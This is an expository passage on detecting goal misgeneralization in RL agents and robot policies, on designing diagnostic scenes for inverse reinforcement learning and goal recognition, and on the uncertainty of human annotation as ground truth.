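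In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why training may not correct a wrong goal when few scenes distinguish it from the right one. They call a scene *non-distinguishing* if every best policy for the wrong goal is also a best policy for the right one. If the total reward in each scene lies between 0 and 1, and 1% of training scenes distinguish the goals, an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average reward may therefore never correct the goal. In their experiments, ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing scenes to produce the right goal in two tasks and about 1% in a third.

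A second program then chose training scenes where the agent's regret was high. For a mouse that heads for the corner instead of the cheese, these are scenes with the cheese somewhere else. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, every version of this method learned the right goal even when only 1% of scenes distinguished the two goals. In the task with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly. The method also depends on a reliable reward in the unusual scenes. A learner that has only demonstrations would have to get that information from the demonstrator.

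Fang and colleagues found the same kind of failure in robot policies learned from demonstrations. They kept the LIBERO scenes but gave different instructions that could also be carried out in them. π0.5 completed the requested task in 13.2% of trials and the original task in 60.9%. The low success rate on the requested tasks partly reflects a lack of practice with them, but the 60.9% is better evidence of a wrong target, because the robot skilfully did something nobody had asked for. Removing the original task's object from one group of scenes raised success on the new instructions from 24.4% to 54.4%, so that object had been attracting the robot.

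Fang and colleagues' remedy compares the actions the policy proposes with and without the instruction, then exaggerates the difference. The best version raised the success rate to 21.7%, but the robot still did the original task 36.2% of the time.

### Building a scene that separates the goals

A stronger test uses a scene in which the candidate goals call for different actions. The researcher watches the demonstrator in that scene to find out what the demonstrator wanted, or runs the robot there to find out what it has learned.

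In ordinary CoinRun levels, "go right" and "go to the end wall" lead to the same behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues tested their agent with a wall it could pass through. The agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, which is strong evidence for "go right". But a second network, which the agent used in training to estimate future reward, gave the highest value to standing just before the wall. A researcher who inferred the goal from that network would have predicted the wrong behaviour. Evidence from inside a policy, such as the tests on intent vectors, therefore needs checking against what the policy does.

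A test can also show which goal an agent learned when its training was consistent with more than one. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape. Whether that is a mistake depends on which of the two the designer wanted it to follow.

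In the cracker box example, suppose tidying and clearing are equally likely goals. A researcher who can watch the person in one more scene can choose the one that should reduce uncertainty the most. Two equally likely goals have an entropy of 1 bit. The expected information from a scene is this entropy minus the average entropy that remains after seeing what the person does. The table assumes plausible probabilities for each scene.

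| Scene | Box goes to storage if tidying | Box goes to storage if clearing | Probability of tidying if it does | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box in the way, storage is the nearest free place | 95% | 90% | 0.51 | 0.01 bits |
| Box in the way, another free place is just as near | 95% | 50% | 0.66 | 0.21 bits |
| Box well away from the path | 95% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.71 bits |

In the last scene, the researcher ends up 95% sure of one of the two goals, whatever the person does. This reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.29 bits, so one demonstration provides 0.71 bits of information, about as much as a hundred demonstrations in the first scene.

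Choosing the scene where the person's action is hardest to predict would be a mistake, because that action may reveal nothing about the goal. For example, nobody can predict which of two identical mugs someone will pick, but the choice is uninformative. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) show in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an earlier method can get stuck this way. Their simulated world has a "jail" that nobody can leave. Every action there is equally good, so a noisily rational demonstrator acts at random, and the earlier method can keep requesting demonstrations from the jail forever. Bajgar and colleagues also point out that some information doesn't affect what the learner should do. If tidying and clearing lead to the same actions in every kitchen where the robot will work, nobody needs to find out which goal is right.

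A planner can help design scenes too. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) defines the *worst-case distinctiveness* of two goals as the largest number of opening steps their plans can share. Suppose goal A is four squares east and one north of the agent, and goal B is four east and one south. An efficient agent can go east four times before revealing its goal, so the value is 4. If the researcher blocks the square immediately east of the agent, it has to go north first for A and south first for B. Both routes still take five steps, but the first step now reveals the goal, so the value is 0. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) also considers unblocking squares.

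Villin and colleagues extended scene selection to whole reward functions. Their program tracks which parts of the reward are still uncertain and requests a demonstration in the environment that should reveal the most about them. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already proposed choosing environments, but without guaranteeing how many demonstrations would be enough. In a test with 100 simulated mazes, 20 demonstrations in chosen mazes worked as well as 100 demonstrations collected by sampling the mazes in turn. The version with a mathematical guarantee starts by sampling the mazes in turn, and it needed about 60 demonstrations to do as well. Choosing among environments doesn't help if they all reveal the same things.

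The program often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert then wandered at random, which showed it had no preference among the squares it could reach. A person would more likely stop or ask what was going on, so this result may not hold for human demonstrators. The method also assumes the learner knows how noisy the expert's choices are.

A diagnostic scene can separate only the goals somebody has thought of. The best scene in the table doesn't distinguish tidying boxes away from keeping worktops empty, because a person with either goal would put the distant cracker box in storage. The researcher would need another scene, perhaps with the box on the floor.

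When building a scene is impractical, the researcher can describe it to the person and ask, "Would you have moved the box if it had been over there?" This is quick, but the answer is a prediction of their own behaviour, which could be wrong.

### Who decides what the right answer is

All the measures except held-out likelihood need a standard of correctness, which is uncertain for human behaviour. In *PTSD is associated with impaired event processing and memory for everyday events*, 127 people divided videos of about four to six minutes into meaningful activities. They marked 29 boundaries per video on average, but individual counts ranged from 1 to 142. Average agreement with the group, on the scale from 0 to 1, was 0.59 for people with post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.63 for the others. If a program agrees with the group about as well as a typical person does, its remaining disagreement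 may not be error.

Combining people's answers can also create a false standard. If half the annotators mark a boundary at 4 seconds, when the hand grasps the box, and half at 6 seconds, when the box leaves the path, the average is 5 seconds, which nobody marked. It is better to compare the program with each annotator separately and report how well the annotators agree.

Asking the demonstrators has problems too, because they may not have put their subgoals into words and may leave out steps, as the people who wrote the memory-module instructions did. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by giving each person a final goal beforehand, but they still won't know which subgoals the person chose along the way.

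For those subgoals, people's behavior when the scene changes may be better evidence than what they say. If someone always sets the bowl on the counter before moving it to the stove, the researcher can take away the counter. Someone who used it only to rest their arms may use a chair instead, or carry the bowl straight across. But removing the counter could also lead the person to adopt a new subgoal, so this test doesn't show for certain what they intended the first time.
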